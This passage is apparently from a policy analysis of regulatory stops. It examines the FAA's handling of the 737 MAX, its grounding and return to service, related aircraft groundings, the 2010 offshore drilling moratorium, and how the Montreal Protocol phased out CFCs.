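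MCAS had also misfired on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before its crash, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew recover. By December 2018, one of the two crews known to have faced the problem had lost the aircraft. Neither crew had seen the directive, so the FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better, but it had little evidence that they would do fifty times better. Ethiopian Airlines said that its pilots had received training based on the new guidance. The crew of flight 302 began the procedure but could not save the aircraft.

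Nobody has explained publicly how the FAA's analysts arrived at 1 in 100. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". He said he had chosen 1 in 100 for a different analysis after asking several FAA pilots how often a crew would mishandle a particular failure. Their answers differed wildly, and he settled on an average that seemed reasonable.

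Congress ordered an outside review of the method after the crashes. The FAA refused to discuss its MAX analysis with the reviewers, so the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) covers only the general method. It found no guidance on handling uncertainty and no proper way of estimating how reliably crews respond. The FAA did not require an independent check of the results and had only one recognised expert in the method.

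The National Academies recommended that analysts give a range as well as a single estimate. If the whole range is above or below the FAA's limit, the decision is clear. If it straddles the limit, the agency should gather more data or rely more on other principles, such as having a backup for every vital function. The FAA's Seattle office already treated a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe as a reason to call an aircraft unsafe. But it decided how urgently to act using only two TARAM outputs, the risk to the fleet over the next 90 days and the time until the accumulated risk reached the limit. MCAS depended on one sensor, so if the office had also considered single failures when judging urgency, there would have been a case for grounding the MAX in December, whatever anyone assumed about pilots.

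### From 10 to 13 March 2019

Flight 302 crashed on the morning of Sunday 10 March. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining MAX aircraft the same day.

On Monday China ordered its airlines to ground their 96 MAXs, about a quarter of the world's total. China's regulator pointed out that both crashes involved new aircraft of the same type shortly after take-off, and said that it had zero tolerance for safety hazards. The same day, the FAA sent foreign regulators a notice supporting continued flights. It acknowledged that others were comparing the crash with Lion Air's, but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions.

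On Tuesday Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany grounded the aircraft, and the European Union's aviation safety agency then suspended MAX flights throughout its territory. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump to assure him the MAX was safe. At 6:10 that evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

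Some of his staff disagreed. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that engineers in the Seattle office had recommended a grounding during the investigation because the two crashes looked alike to them. On 12 March, one of them drafted a new risk analysis that put the danger at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An FAA official told the inspector general that the analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days, according to NBC San Diego. The December analysis implied a chance of about 0.7 percent for 387 aircraft over the same period.

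The engineer never finished the draft, and managers did not review it, because the FAA lacked detailed flight data. The agency had told FlightGlobal in 2019 that an analysis "completed" on 12 March supported the grounding, which is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's account. News reports of his findings also differ. Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* presents the episode as officials overruling their experts, while AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* says they were waiting for better data. Both descriptions fit the facts. Some early data suggested the crashes had different causes, and the inspector general concluded that waiting was normal FAA practice, though he called the agency's processes outdated.

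On Wednesday 13 March Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, closed Canadian airspace to the MAX, citing new satellite tracking data. That morning Boeing asked for an urgent call with Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety. Its staff showed him the paths of the two flights laid over each other. They also said a part investigators had found in the wreckage showed that the wing flaps were retracted, and MCAS works only when they are. Bahrami later told congressional staff that he then went to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". Boeing publicly recommended a worldwide suspension the same day, while repeating that it had full confidence in the aircraft. The FAA issued its order at 3 p.m., after 51 other regulators had acted.

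The FAA was criticized most for these three days, but the earlier delay was more dangerous because the MAX flew without a fix for more than four months between the two crashes. Even if the whole fleet had a 25 percent chance of a crash in 60 days, the chance over three days was only about 1.4 percent, and much of the fleet had already stopped flying.

### The legal basis for the grounding

The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cites a law that lets the agency's head issue orders with immediate effect on finding "that an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce and requires immediate action". The law does not require the FAA to prove what caused an accident.

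The FAA cited the wreckage and the refined satellite data, which it said together showed similarities between the crashes "that warrant further investigation of the possibility of a shared cause". The FDA had far more evidence than this against Vioxx after the VIGOR trial, but revoking a drug's approval required a stronger case than grounding a plane.

The order applied to US airlines everywhere and to anyone flying a MAX in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs or testing. Airlines that disobeyed risked losing their operating certificates, and pilots risked losing their licences. The order had no expiry date, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

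### Why the stop worked, and what it cost

Grounding the MAX was easy once regulators had decided to do it. Just 59 airlines operated all 387 aircraft, and each aircraft was on a national register. US carriers had 74 of the aircraft. About 30 aircraft were flying over the United States when the order came, and they landed as planned. By 18 March the entire fleet was on the ground worldwide, where MCAS could not endanger anyone. Airlines later flew some aircraft to storage with the flaps extended, which kept MCAS from activating.

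The MAX had also carried passengers for less than two years, and it was making about 8,600 flights a week, roughly 1 percent of the world's total. When it was grounded, airlines kept older aircraft in service, leased others and cancelled some flights. If the flaw had been discovered after all 4,800 aircraft were in service, a grounding would have disrupted air travel across the world, and regulators would have felt much more pressure to rely on the pilots instead.

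Boeing had a harder time. It kept building aircraft it could not deliver, had about 400 in storage by December 2019, and stopped production from January to May 2020. The US grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA approved new software and pilot training. It cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*, and customers cancelled about 1,200 orders.

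A cost-benefit calculation might not have favoured grounding the aircraft in December 2018. The FAA's projection works out at about 190 deaths per crash. With 0.018 crashes expected over six months, that is 3.4 expected deaths. The US Transportation Department then valued each death prevented at roughly $10 million, so avoiding them would be worth about $34 million, or about $340 million if 1 crew in 10 failed. Boeing's losses during the actual grounding averaged about $1 billion a month.

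This comparison exaggerates the cost of stopping. Some of Boeing's $20 billion went on fines and compensation for the crashes, and some went to airlines, which was a loss to Boeing but not to society as a whole. The comparison also leaves out most of the harm a second crash would do beyond the deaths, including the loss of trust that helped to keep the MAX on the ground for so long. For Boeing alone, it was worth paying about $3.2 billion to avoid a 16 percent chance of losing $20 billion. A pause of a few weeks would probably have cost less. But Boeing badly underestimated how long the software fix would take, and a grounding in December might have lasted many months too.

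### A stop that a court blocked

Nine years earlier, another US agency had ordered a stop before anyone knew the cause of an accident, and a court blocked the order within four weeks. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. Crews at 33 wells stopped work as soon as they could leave the wells safely.

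Hornbeck Offshore Services, a Louisiana company whose ships supply the rigs, sued. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction because he found it was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal ground for overturning an agency's decision. He said the government had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an immediate danger, and asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" The government's safety report treated deep water as starting at 1,000 feet and never mentioned the moratorium's 500-foot threshold. The report also gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, when several of them objected to it.

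All the grounded MAX aircraft had nearly the same design, and two had crashed in similar ways. The rigs had different owners, crews and equipment, and most had good safety records. The government still had an argument for a broad stop, because nobody could say which other rigs were safe until investigators knew why the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, the set of valves meant to seal the well, had failed. Responders to the spill were also using the ships and equipment they would need for a second blowout.

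Salazar made these points more fully in a new order on 12 July, which defined the banned drilling by the type of blowout preventer instead of by water depth. It covered most of the same rigs, and he lifted it on 12 October. Feldman held the government in contempt for evading his injunction, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2012.

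## Deciding when a grounded technology may return

The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX had no expiry date, so Boeing and the airlines could not wait it out. Someone had to set return conditions and judge whether they had been met. Return conditions are what a maker or operator must show or repair before using the technology again. The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, 616 days after its own order and 619 days after Ethiopian Airlines first parked its aircraft.

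### Clearing the 737 MAX

According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), an investigation by the agency, Boeing, foreign regulators and several review panels identified seven safety issues behind the two crashes. Boeing then rewrote the software. The FAA tested how it behaved when components failed, watched crews from four airlines use it, audited how Boeing had developed it, and flew the certification tests in the summer of 2020.

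A Technical Advisory Board checked the redesign separately. Its members came from NASA, the US Air Force, a government transport research centre and the FAA, but none had worked on the MAX's original certification. When the families of those killed on flight 302 asked for a new independent panel, the FAA replied that the board already met that description. The board was only partly independent, since the FAA had commissioned it and supplied some of its members. Foreign regulators were a stronger check because they could keep the aircraft out of their airspace whatever the FAA decided.

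Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union joined the FAA in testing the new training on airline pilots with varied experience. They concluded that MAX pilots needed to train in a full flight simulator, which Boeing had tried to spare its customers. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, took the training and flew the aircraft for two hours, though a flight that short reveals little about a rare failure.

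The FAA published its proposed conditions in August 2020 and received about 230 submissions. Some asked it to ground the MAX permanently, arguing that the design was old or the original certification was tainted. The agency answered in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) that the repairs fixed the unsafe condition, so it "lacks a factual basis" for a permanent ban.

The families and the British pilots' union wanted MCAS to use at least three sensor readings instead of two. With three, a computer can usually identify the wrong one and keep working. The FAA said that MCAS only had to switch itself off when the sensors disagreed, because pilots could fly and land safely without it.

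### What each aircraft needed

The directive barred every existing American MAX from flying until its operator had:

1. installed new software on both flight control computers and verified it;
2. revised the flight manual, with new checklists for a runaway stabiliser and for unreliable instruments;
3. installed display software that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree;
4. rerouted the stabiliser wiring to keep certain wires apart;
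5. tested the angle-of-attack sensors;
6. flown a readiness flight once the other work was complete.

Airlines also had to train their pilots and service aircraft that had stood idle for months. They faced stricter rules on flying with certain flight-control equipment out of order.

The new software compares both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and tells the crew. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can no longer push the nose down harder than pilots can counter with the control column alone. With these changes, the FAA's guess about how many crews would mishandle a misfire mattered much less.

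The FAA lifted the grounding in stages. The order rescinding it took effect immediately for foreign aircraft in American airspace and for newly certified aircraft, which Boeing had to build to the amended design. The FAA could still keep out foreign aircraft whose own regulators had not required an equivalent fix. For the existing American fleet, the ban ended only when the FAA published the directive two days later, so there was no gap when an unrepaired aircraft could legally carry passengers.

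By the FAA's estimates, the repair cost at most $11,610 per aircraft, or about $836,000 for the 72 on the American register, excluding the readiness flights and pilot training. The grounding cost Boeing far more, at least $20 billion. The repair was cheap to fit, but it took 20 months to decide what it should be and show that it worked.

### Six weeks that became two years

In November 2018, Boeing expected to redesign the software in about six weeks. It presented a new version in March 2019, two weeks after the grounding. In late June, FAA test pilots found that a fault in how the flight computer processed data could hamper a crew's recovery from a runaway stabiliser. Boeing then changed the architecture so that the two flight computers worked simultaneously and checked each other. Testing of how this version handled failures did not finish until August 2020.

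Boeing kept underestimating the delay. In December 2019 the FAA told the company that its schedule was unrealistic, and in January 2020 Boeing predicted a return in mid-2020. The original six-week estimate was for a much smaller job, since the FAA eventually required Boeing to completely replace the flight computer software and also required new wiring and training. But the job grew because reviewers kept finding problems, which is a good reason not to plan around a manufacturer's first estimate.

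If the FAA had promised to lift the grounding in July 2019, the month it first expected a fix to be ready, it would have learned of the computer fault only days before the deadline.

### Regulators that waited longer

Canada cleared the MAX on 18 January 2021 and the European Union on 27 January. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had done its own extended review of the design, which it summarised in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Both regulators wanted pilots to be able to silence the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, if they were sure it had gone off by mistake. EASA also withheld permission for some precision approaches until Boeing supplied more data.

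India waited until August 2021 and Indonesia, where the Lion Air flight had crashed, until the end of December. China's regulator said it wanted certified design changes, effective pilot training and clear conclusions from both crash investigations. It cleared the aircraft in December 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on one until January 2023, nearly four years after the grounding. Ethiopia had published its final report on flight 302 three weeks earlier. Weak demand during the pandemic and China's trade dispute with the United States probably also contributed to the delay, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to caution.

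The Canadian and European reviews kept the aircraft grounded about two months longer than the FAA did, and they gave crews a way to deal with a distracting false alarm. The safety benefit of the longest delays is less clear, since airlines elsewhere were by then flying the repaired aircraft every day.

### Three other groundings

Regulators have sometimes let aircraft return with much less known about the cause.

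| Aircraft | US grounding | US release | What was known at release | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 | January 2013 | April 2013 | Batteries overheated, for unknown reasons | Redesigned battery inside a steel enclosure |
| 737 MAX | March 2019 | November 2020 | How MCAS and the sensor had failed | New software, wiring and training |
| 737 MAX 9 | 6 January 2024 | 24 January 2024 | Some door plugs had loose bolts | Inspection and repair of each aircraft |
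| MD-11 freighter | November 2025 | May 2026 | Which part had failed; final report pending | Replacement of the part |

In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later another overheated during a flight in Japan. The FAA and then other regulators grounded the 787, stopping all 50 in service. Engineers could not find what had started the overheating. Boeing put more insulation between the battery's cells, changed the charger, and sealed the battery in a steel box that vented smoke and gas outside the aircraft. The FAA accepted these changes after about three months because the box would protect the aircraft even if a battery failed again. In January 2014 a battery overheated on a parked Japan Airlines 787, and the damage stayed inside the box.

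The MAX 9 could return to service after inspection and any necessary repairs, without a redesign. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded the 171 aircraft with door plugs. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) prohibited further flight until an operator had inspected the aircraft and corrected any faults. Alaska and United found loose bolts on several aircraft. The FAA approved the final inspection method on 24 January, and Alaska resumed flights two days later, 20 days after the grounding.

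Inspectors could check directly whether a door plug was secure, so each aircraft could be judged by its own inspection. It was harder to establish why Boeing's factory had released aircraft with insecure plugs. The FAA treated that problem separately, refusing to let Boeing increase MAX production until quality control improved. FAA inspectors had personally certified each new MAX since 2019, yet they had missed the fault on the Alaska aircraft. The FAA had written its 2020 conditions for the MAX's return to address MCAS, and had set aside complaints about Boeing's competence and motives as unrelated to that defect.

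### The MD-11: one company returns, another leaves

On 4 November 2025 the left engine and its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing, broke off a UPS MD-11 freighter taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew and 12 people on the ground. Three days later Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's maker in 1997, advised operators to stop flying the aircraft while it did more engineering analysis, "in an abundance of caution", Michigan Public (2025) reported. The FAA then banned flights until operators had inspected and repaired their MD-11s by a method it had approved. No such method existed yet, and producing one took six months.

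Investigators found fatigue cracks in the pylon and traced the problem to a bearing in its mount. Boeing and the FAA had known that these bearings could fail but had not understood that a failure could break the mount, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026). Boeing had persuaded the FAA to let airlines go 29,260 flights between required inspections, up from 19,900. The bearings sit so deep in the mount that mechanics have to remove the engine to examine them properly.

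FedEx and Boeing developed a new part, and the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the MD-11 to service. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that each aircraft had to have the part replaced and that FedEx gave its pilots a refresher course. FedEx made a test flight on 9 May 2026 and resumed commercial flights the next day. The aircraft returned well before the final report on the crash, which investigators in July expected to publish late in 2026 or early in 2027.

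UPS retired its whole MD-11 fleet instead. It had announced in 2023 that it would start replacing the type, so the crash brought forward a planned exit. FedEx said it needed its MD-11s until 2032 to meet rising demand. The grounding cost FedEx about $175 million, according to *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026), or roughly $1 million per aircraft per month. *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026) reports that by December 2026 FedEx was flying 24 of its 28 remaining MD-11s, at an average age of 33 years.

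That month FedEx announced an order for 16 Boeing 777 freighters. Eight are due by 2029. The other eight, due between 2032 and 2034, are a version that regulators have not yet certified. BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) notes that the existing 777 freighter is the only large widebody cargo aircraft in production. FedEx therefore could not have replaced its MD-11s quickly.

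Louisville's congressman had asked the FAA in April to ground the MD-11 permanently. McGarvey (2026) counted at least ten accidents that had destroyed an MD-11 since 1990, and wrote that the type had the highest rate of such losses of any widebody airliner still flying in the United States. He also cited its instability on landing, which a new bearing does not fix. In late November 2026 a FedEx MD-11 ran off the end of a runway in Miami, and investigators have not yet said why. The FAA's procedure can establish that a known defect is fixed, but critics of the MD-11, like those of the MAX, were asking whether the aircraft as a whole was safe enough to keep.

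### Returning on a date or on proof

A stop with a fixed end date, such as the six-month drilling moratorium of 2010, lets companies plan and forces the authorities to justify any extension. But somebody has to choose the date before knowing how long the repair will take, and the people best placed to estimate that usually work for the manufacturer. As the date approaches, customers have booked flights and suppliers have hired staff, so delaying the return to fix a newly discovered fault becomes expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) recounts that the House investigation into the MAX found that schedule, cost and production pressure at Boeing compromised safety. A promised return date would have put similar pressure on the repair.

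Requiring proof avoids this, but the authorities have to say what would count as proof. Safe flights alone would take too long. If an aircraft crashes once in a million flights on average, the chance of 3 million flights without a crash is about

*e*⁻³ ≈ 5 percent

so it takes about 3 million crash-free flights to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is lower than that. At the 8,600 flights a week the MAX was making before the grounding, this would take almost seven years, with passengers bearing the risk. Regulators instead relied on understanding how the aircraft had failed, changing the design and testing the change. This works much better for a faulty sensor than for a danger nobody can explain.

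Too strict a standard can keep a useful technology idle indefinitely. If the FAA had insisted on knowing why the 787's batteries overheated, the aircraft might never have returned, because American and Japanese investigators still could not fully explain the overheating in 2014. Officials also have a personal reason to ask for one more test, since they will take the blame if an aircraft they release crashes, but hardly anyone will blame them for keeping a safe one grounded. The manufacturer has the opposite incentive and knows more about the product.

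A deadline for reviewing the evidence is safer than a deadline for return. Authorities could publish draft conditions early, report at fixed intervals on which ones remain unmet, and explain any they add. The FAA issued regular updates on the MAX, but it did not formally propose its conditions until almost 17 months into the grounding. Until then, airlines had no definite list of work to prepare for, and outsiders could not easily tell whether further delays came from a new danger or from slow paperwork.

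## Finding substitutes: the phase-out of CFCs

FedEx kept its ageing MD-11s because it could not quickly buy replacements. Other withdrawals have needed substitutes too, such as new inflators for airbags, or coal and wind power in place of reactors. The best-known success is the phase-out of CFCs, which refrigerator makers still relied on for cooling in the 1980s even though they damaged the ozone layer. In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use, and Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calculates that production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

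A common explanation for the success of the CFC phase-out is that substitutes already existed. If so, the phase-out offers little guidance on withdrawing technologies that nobody yet knows how to replace.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Companies began using CFCs as refrigerants around 1930, in place of gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs are neither, and they are cheap and do not corrode metal. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean circuit boards.

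The same stability makes them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), and the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) reacts with a free oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so it can go on to destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The UN Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), a summary of expert findings, predicted that each 1 percent loss of ozone would raise the rate of non-melanoma skin cancer by 3 percent and leave 100,000 more people blind from cataracts.

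### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying ozone. Nobody had yet measured any loss, but American shoppers began to avoid spray cans. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other companies followed. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries did the same at about that time.

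Aerosols had been the largest use of CFCs, and world production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. But governments did little more. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses in 1980, and industry blocked them. The scientific case also seemed to weaken, as the US National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. Meanwhile, manufacturers were using more CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam.

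In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes were responsible. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before they had an answer. Research aircraft then found chlorine monoxide in the hole, and in March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were the cause. The models had missed the hole because they left out reactions on polar clouds that turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone.

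Governments had therefore acted before they knew the cause, as aviation regulators later did with the 737 MAX. However, the governments ordered a gradual cut, so most uses of CFCs stayed legal for years.

### Three timetables

The treaty limited each industrial country's production and consumption of the main CFCs to a share of its 1986 level. Members tightened the limits in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992.

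| Agreement | Permitted share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100 percent from July 1989, 80 percent from July 1993, 50 percent from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 percent from 1995, 15 percent from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 percent from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The Montreal timetable would have allowed a country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 to use 355,000 tonnes from 1995 to 1999: 80,000 a year for the first three years, 65,000 in 1998 and 50,000 in 1999. The London timetable allowed 145,000 tonnes over the same five years, and the Copenhagen timetable only 25,000.

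The original treaty would not have saved the ozone layer. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so their concentration keeps rising unless emissions fall below the small amount that sunlight destroys each year. EPA officials said in 1986 that stopping the rise would take an immediate cut of 85 percent. UNEP calculated that even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double from 3 parts per billion, which was already above the 1.5 to 2 parts per billion at which the ozone hole had appeared.

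The treaty required its members to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the latest scientific and technical evidence. This let governments start with a cut they could agree on and deepen it later without negotiating a new treaty.

### Which uses already had a substitute

The substitutes for CFCs differed greatly from one use to another. UNEP attributed 25 percent of world CFC consumption to refrigeration and air conditioning, 25 percent to foams and 16 percent to solvents. Aerosols and all other uses made up the remaining third, approximately.

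Aerosol manufacturers did have cheap substitutes for CFCs. They could switch to other propellants, pump sprays or roll-on deodorants, as American companies had done in the 1970s. European countries still used CFCs in sprays, so they could make much of the Montreal Protocol's 50 percent cut this way, whereas the United States had already used up its easiest option.

**Solvents.** Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and no single product could replace it in all its uses. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, planned to sell these companies a new solvent, but many switched to water-based cleaning or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

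**Foams.** Some packaging makers could switch to HCFC-22, a related chemical already in production. US regulators approved it for fast-food containers in 1988. CFCs were harder to replace in insulating foam, and UNEP's forecast of an almost complete phase-out by 1995 relied heavily on new chemicals passing their safety tests.

Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a fluid that boiled at the right temperature and was safe to have in a kitchen or car. Chemists knew of two families of compounds to try. Replacing some of a CFC's chlorine with hydrogen gives a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC), which mostly breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Replacing all of it gives a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which does not destroy ozone. The most promising substitute was HFC-134a, but no company had experience selling it. Firms still had to test whether it was toxic, learn to make it cheaply, and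 adapt compressors and lubricants to it. UNEP expected that replacing or converting existing equipment would take up to 15 or 20 years.

Asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. Drug companies had to reformulate the medicine for a new propellant and prove in trials that it still worked. The United States allowed CFC inhalers containing salbutamol, a common asthma drug, until the end of 2008. American patients then lost their cheap generic versions, because the new inhalers were under patent.

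So the common explanation is right for aerosols but wrong for refrigeration, where knowing about a molecule did not mean having a product that worked. It also leaves out how much CFC use people replaced without any substitute chemical. UNEP projected in 1989 that by 2000 HCFCs would take up to 30 percent of the CFC market and HFCs another 10 percent, while different products and processes would meet the remaining 60 percent of demand.

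Expert estimates of how far CFC use could be cut rose quickly once companies had to find alternatives. Parson recounts in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that two American studies in 1979 put the largest achievable cut in US use, at any price, at 25 percent and 50 percent. Ten years later UNEP reported that the world could cut use by 95 to 98 percent by 2000. The figures are not fully comparable, because the United States had already given up most CFC aerosols by 1979 and the later estimate assumed that new chemicals would prove safe.

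Parson credits much of the change to the treaty's technology panel. Its working groups consisted mainly of engineers from companies that used CFCs, and at first excluded the companies that made them. Before 1987, industry experts had gained nothing by telling a regulator that cuts were feasible. Now the engineers had to meet a legal limit and wanted each other's help. They also challenged each other's claims, because they came from firms with competing interests.

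### Why DuPont changed its position

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised in 1975 to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it opposed regulation, warning that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs. DuPont also looked for substitutes. According to Parson's history of the treaty, which Dugoua cites, manufacturers abandoned this research around 1981 because they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Nobody would have bought them at that price with no regulation in prospect.

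In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit on emissions. It said that, given the necessary incentives, substitutes for some uses could be on sale in volume in about five years. It needed those years to test them for toxicity, build factories and adapt customers' equipment.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont expected to profit from the phase-out. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Few companies could make the substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Most customers could afford this, because CFCs were a small part of their costs. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would raise the refrigerator's price by less than 2 percent. DuPont also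 feared that, without an international agreement, the United States would impose stricter rules on its own and give European rivals an advantage.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager who said that firms in this industry "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". CFCs also accounted for only 2.2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1986, far less than Vioxx's share of Merck's revenue.

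Profit does not fully explain the timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the science did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a pamphlet by the environmental group Greenpeace. Later that month, within a week of the panel's report on the ozone hole, DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Its executives said that the science had persuaded them. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and knew that the report would bring tighter limits. Both accounts are plausible. The report probably determined when DuPont acted, but a company without substitutes to sell would have had more reason to dispute it.

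DuPont still resisted a faster timetable. In January 1990 it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects failed industry predictions. A year later DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. Industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production and imports by January 1996, and no such disruption followed.

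DuPont got only part of what it wanted. It lost some of its most profitable sales when the electronics industry switched to water-based cleaning, and Congress taxed the extra profits on scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs. A regulator can use a manufacturer's interest in selling a substitute without letting the manufacturer choose which substitute everybody must buy.

### Whether the treaty produced the substitutes

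Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that inventions made the treaty possible. DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement by 1976 and in 1980 patented a way to make it.

Dugoua tested this by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes, all of them HCFCs or HFCs. Few patents mentioned them before 1987, and the number was not rising. For comparison, Dugoua used industrial air pollutants, such as benzene, that had similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. The main comparison group was the 28 pollutants whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty.

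From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year to about 30. But 40 percent of the patents named more than one molecule, so this method counted some inventions more than once. Dugoua then counted each patent once and compared the total with that for a mix of pollutants weighted to match its earlier path. The resulting increase of 135 percent is probably the better estimate.

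Dugoua found that patents on CFC substitutes rose gradually, with no rush of filings in late 1987, and that 87 percent of the firms that filed them after the treaty had never patented a substitute before. A rush would have suggested that companies had invented the substitutes earlier, kept them secret until the treaty created a market, and then hurried to file before their competitors. DuPont and another producer, Allied, did file some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start on certain processes.

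Patents rose just as sharply for substitutes that consumers never encountered, such as those for industrial chillers, which makes public alarm about the ozone hole a less likely explanation for the rise. The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the domestic laws companies expected, or of the evidence in March 1988 that CFCs had caused the hole. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effect of the London and Copenhagen agreements. Because it is based on patents for 14 chemicals, it doesn't measure the changes in products and processes that UNEP expected to replace most CFC use.

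The evidence fits a process in which research and the treaty helped each other along. Early research convinced governments that a 50 percent cut was possible, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish the research. Economic theory had suggested that treaties were less useful. In a model by the economist Scott Barrett, countries sign large environmental agreements only when the cuts are so cheap that they would have made most of them anyway, but Dugoua points out that the model treats the cost of cutting as fixed.

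Suppose governments will accept cuts costing up to $10 a tonne. The first half of CFC use costs $5 a tonne to eliminate and the second half costs $20, so they agree to eliminate only the first half. While making those cuts, companies learn how to lower the cost of the second half to $8. Three years later, governments can agree to a complete ban. The modest, binding first cut made stopping cheaper, whereas entrenchment usually makes it more expensive over time.

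Benedick (1999) complained in *Contrasting approaches* about "revisionists" who called the treaty an easy victory. He had been the chief American negotiator and was hardly neutral, but the patents support his complaint.

### What held the treaty together

A country that stayed outside the treaty could have kept making cheap CFCs and won customers from countries that had stopped. The treaty therefore barred its members from trading CFCs with non-members and restricted imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. It also threatened to restrict products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. As more countries joined, those outside stood to lose more export markets. The feedback was the same as in Arthur's model of competing technologies, except that it encouraged countries to give up a technology instead of adopting one.

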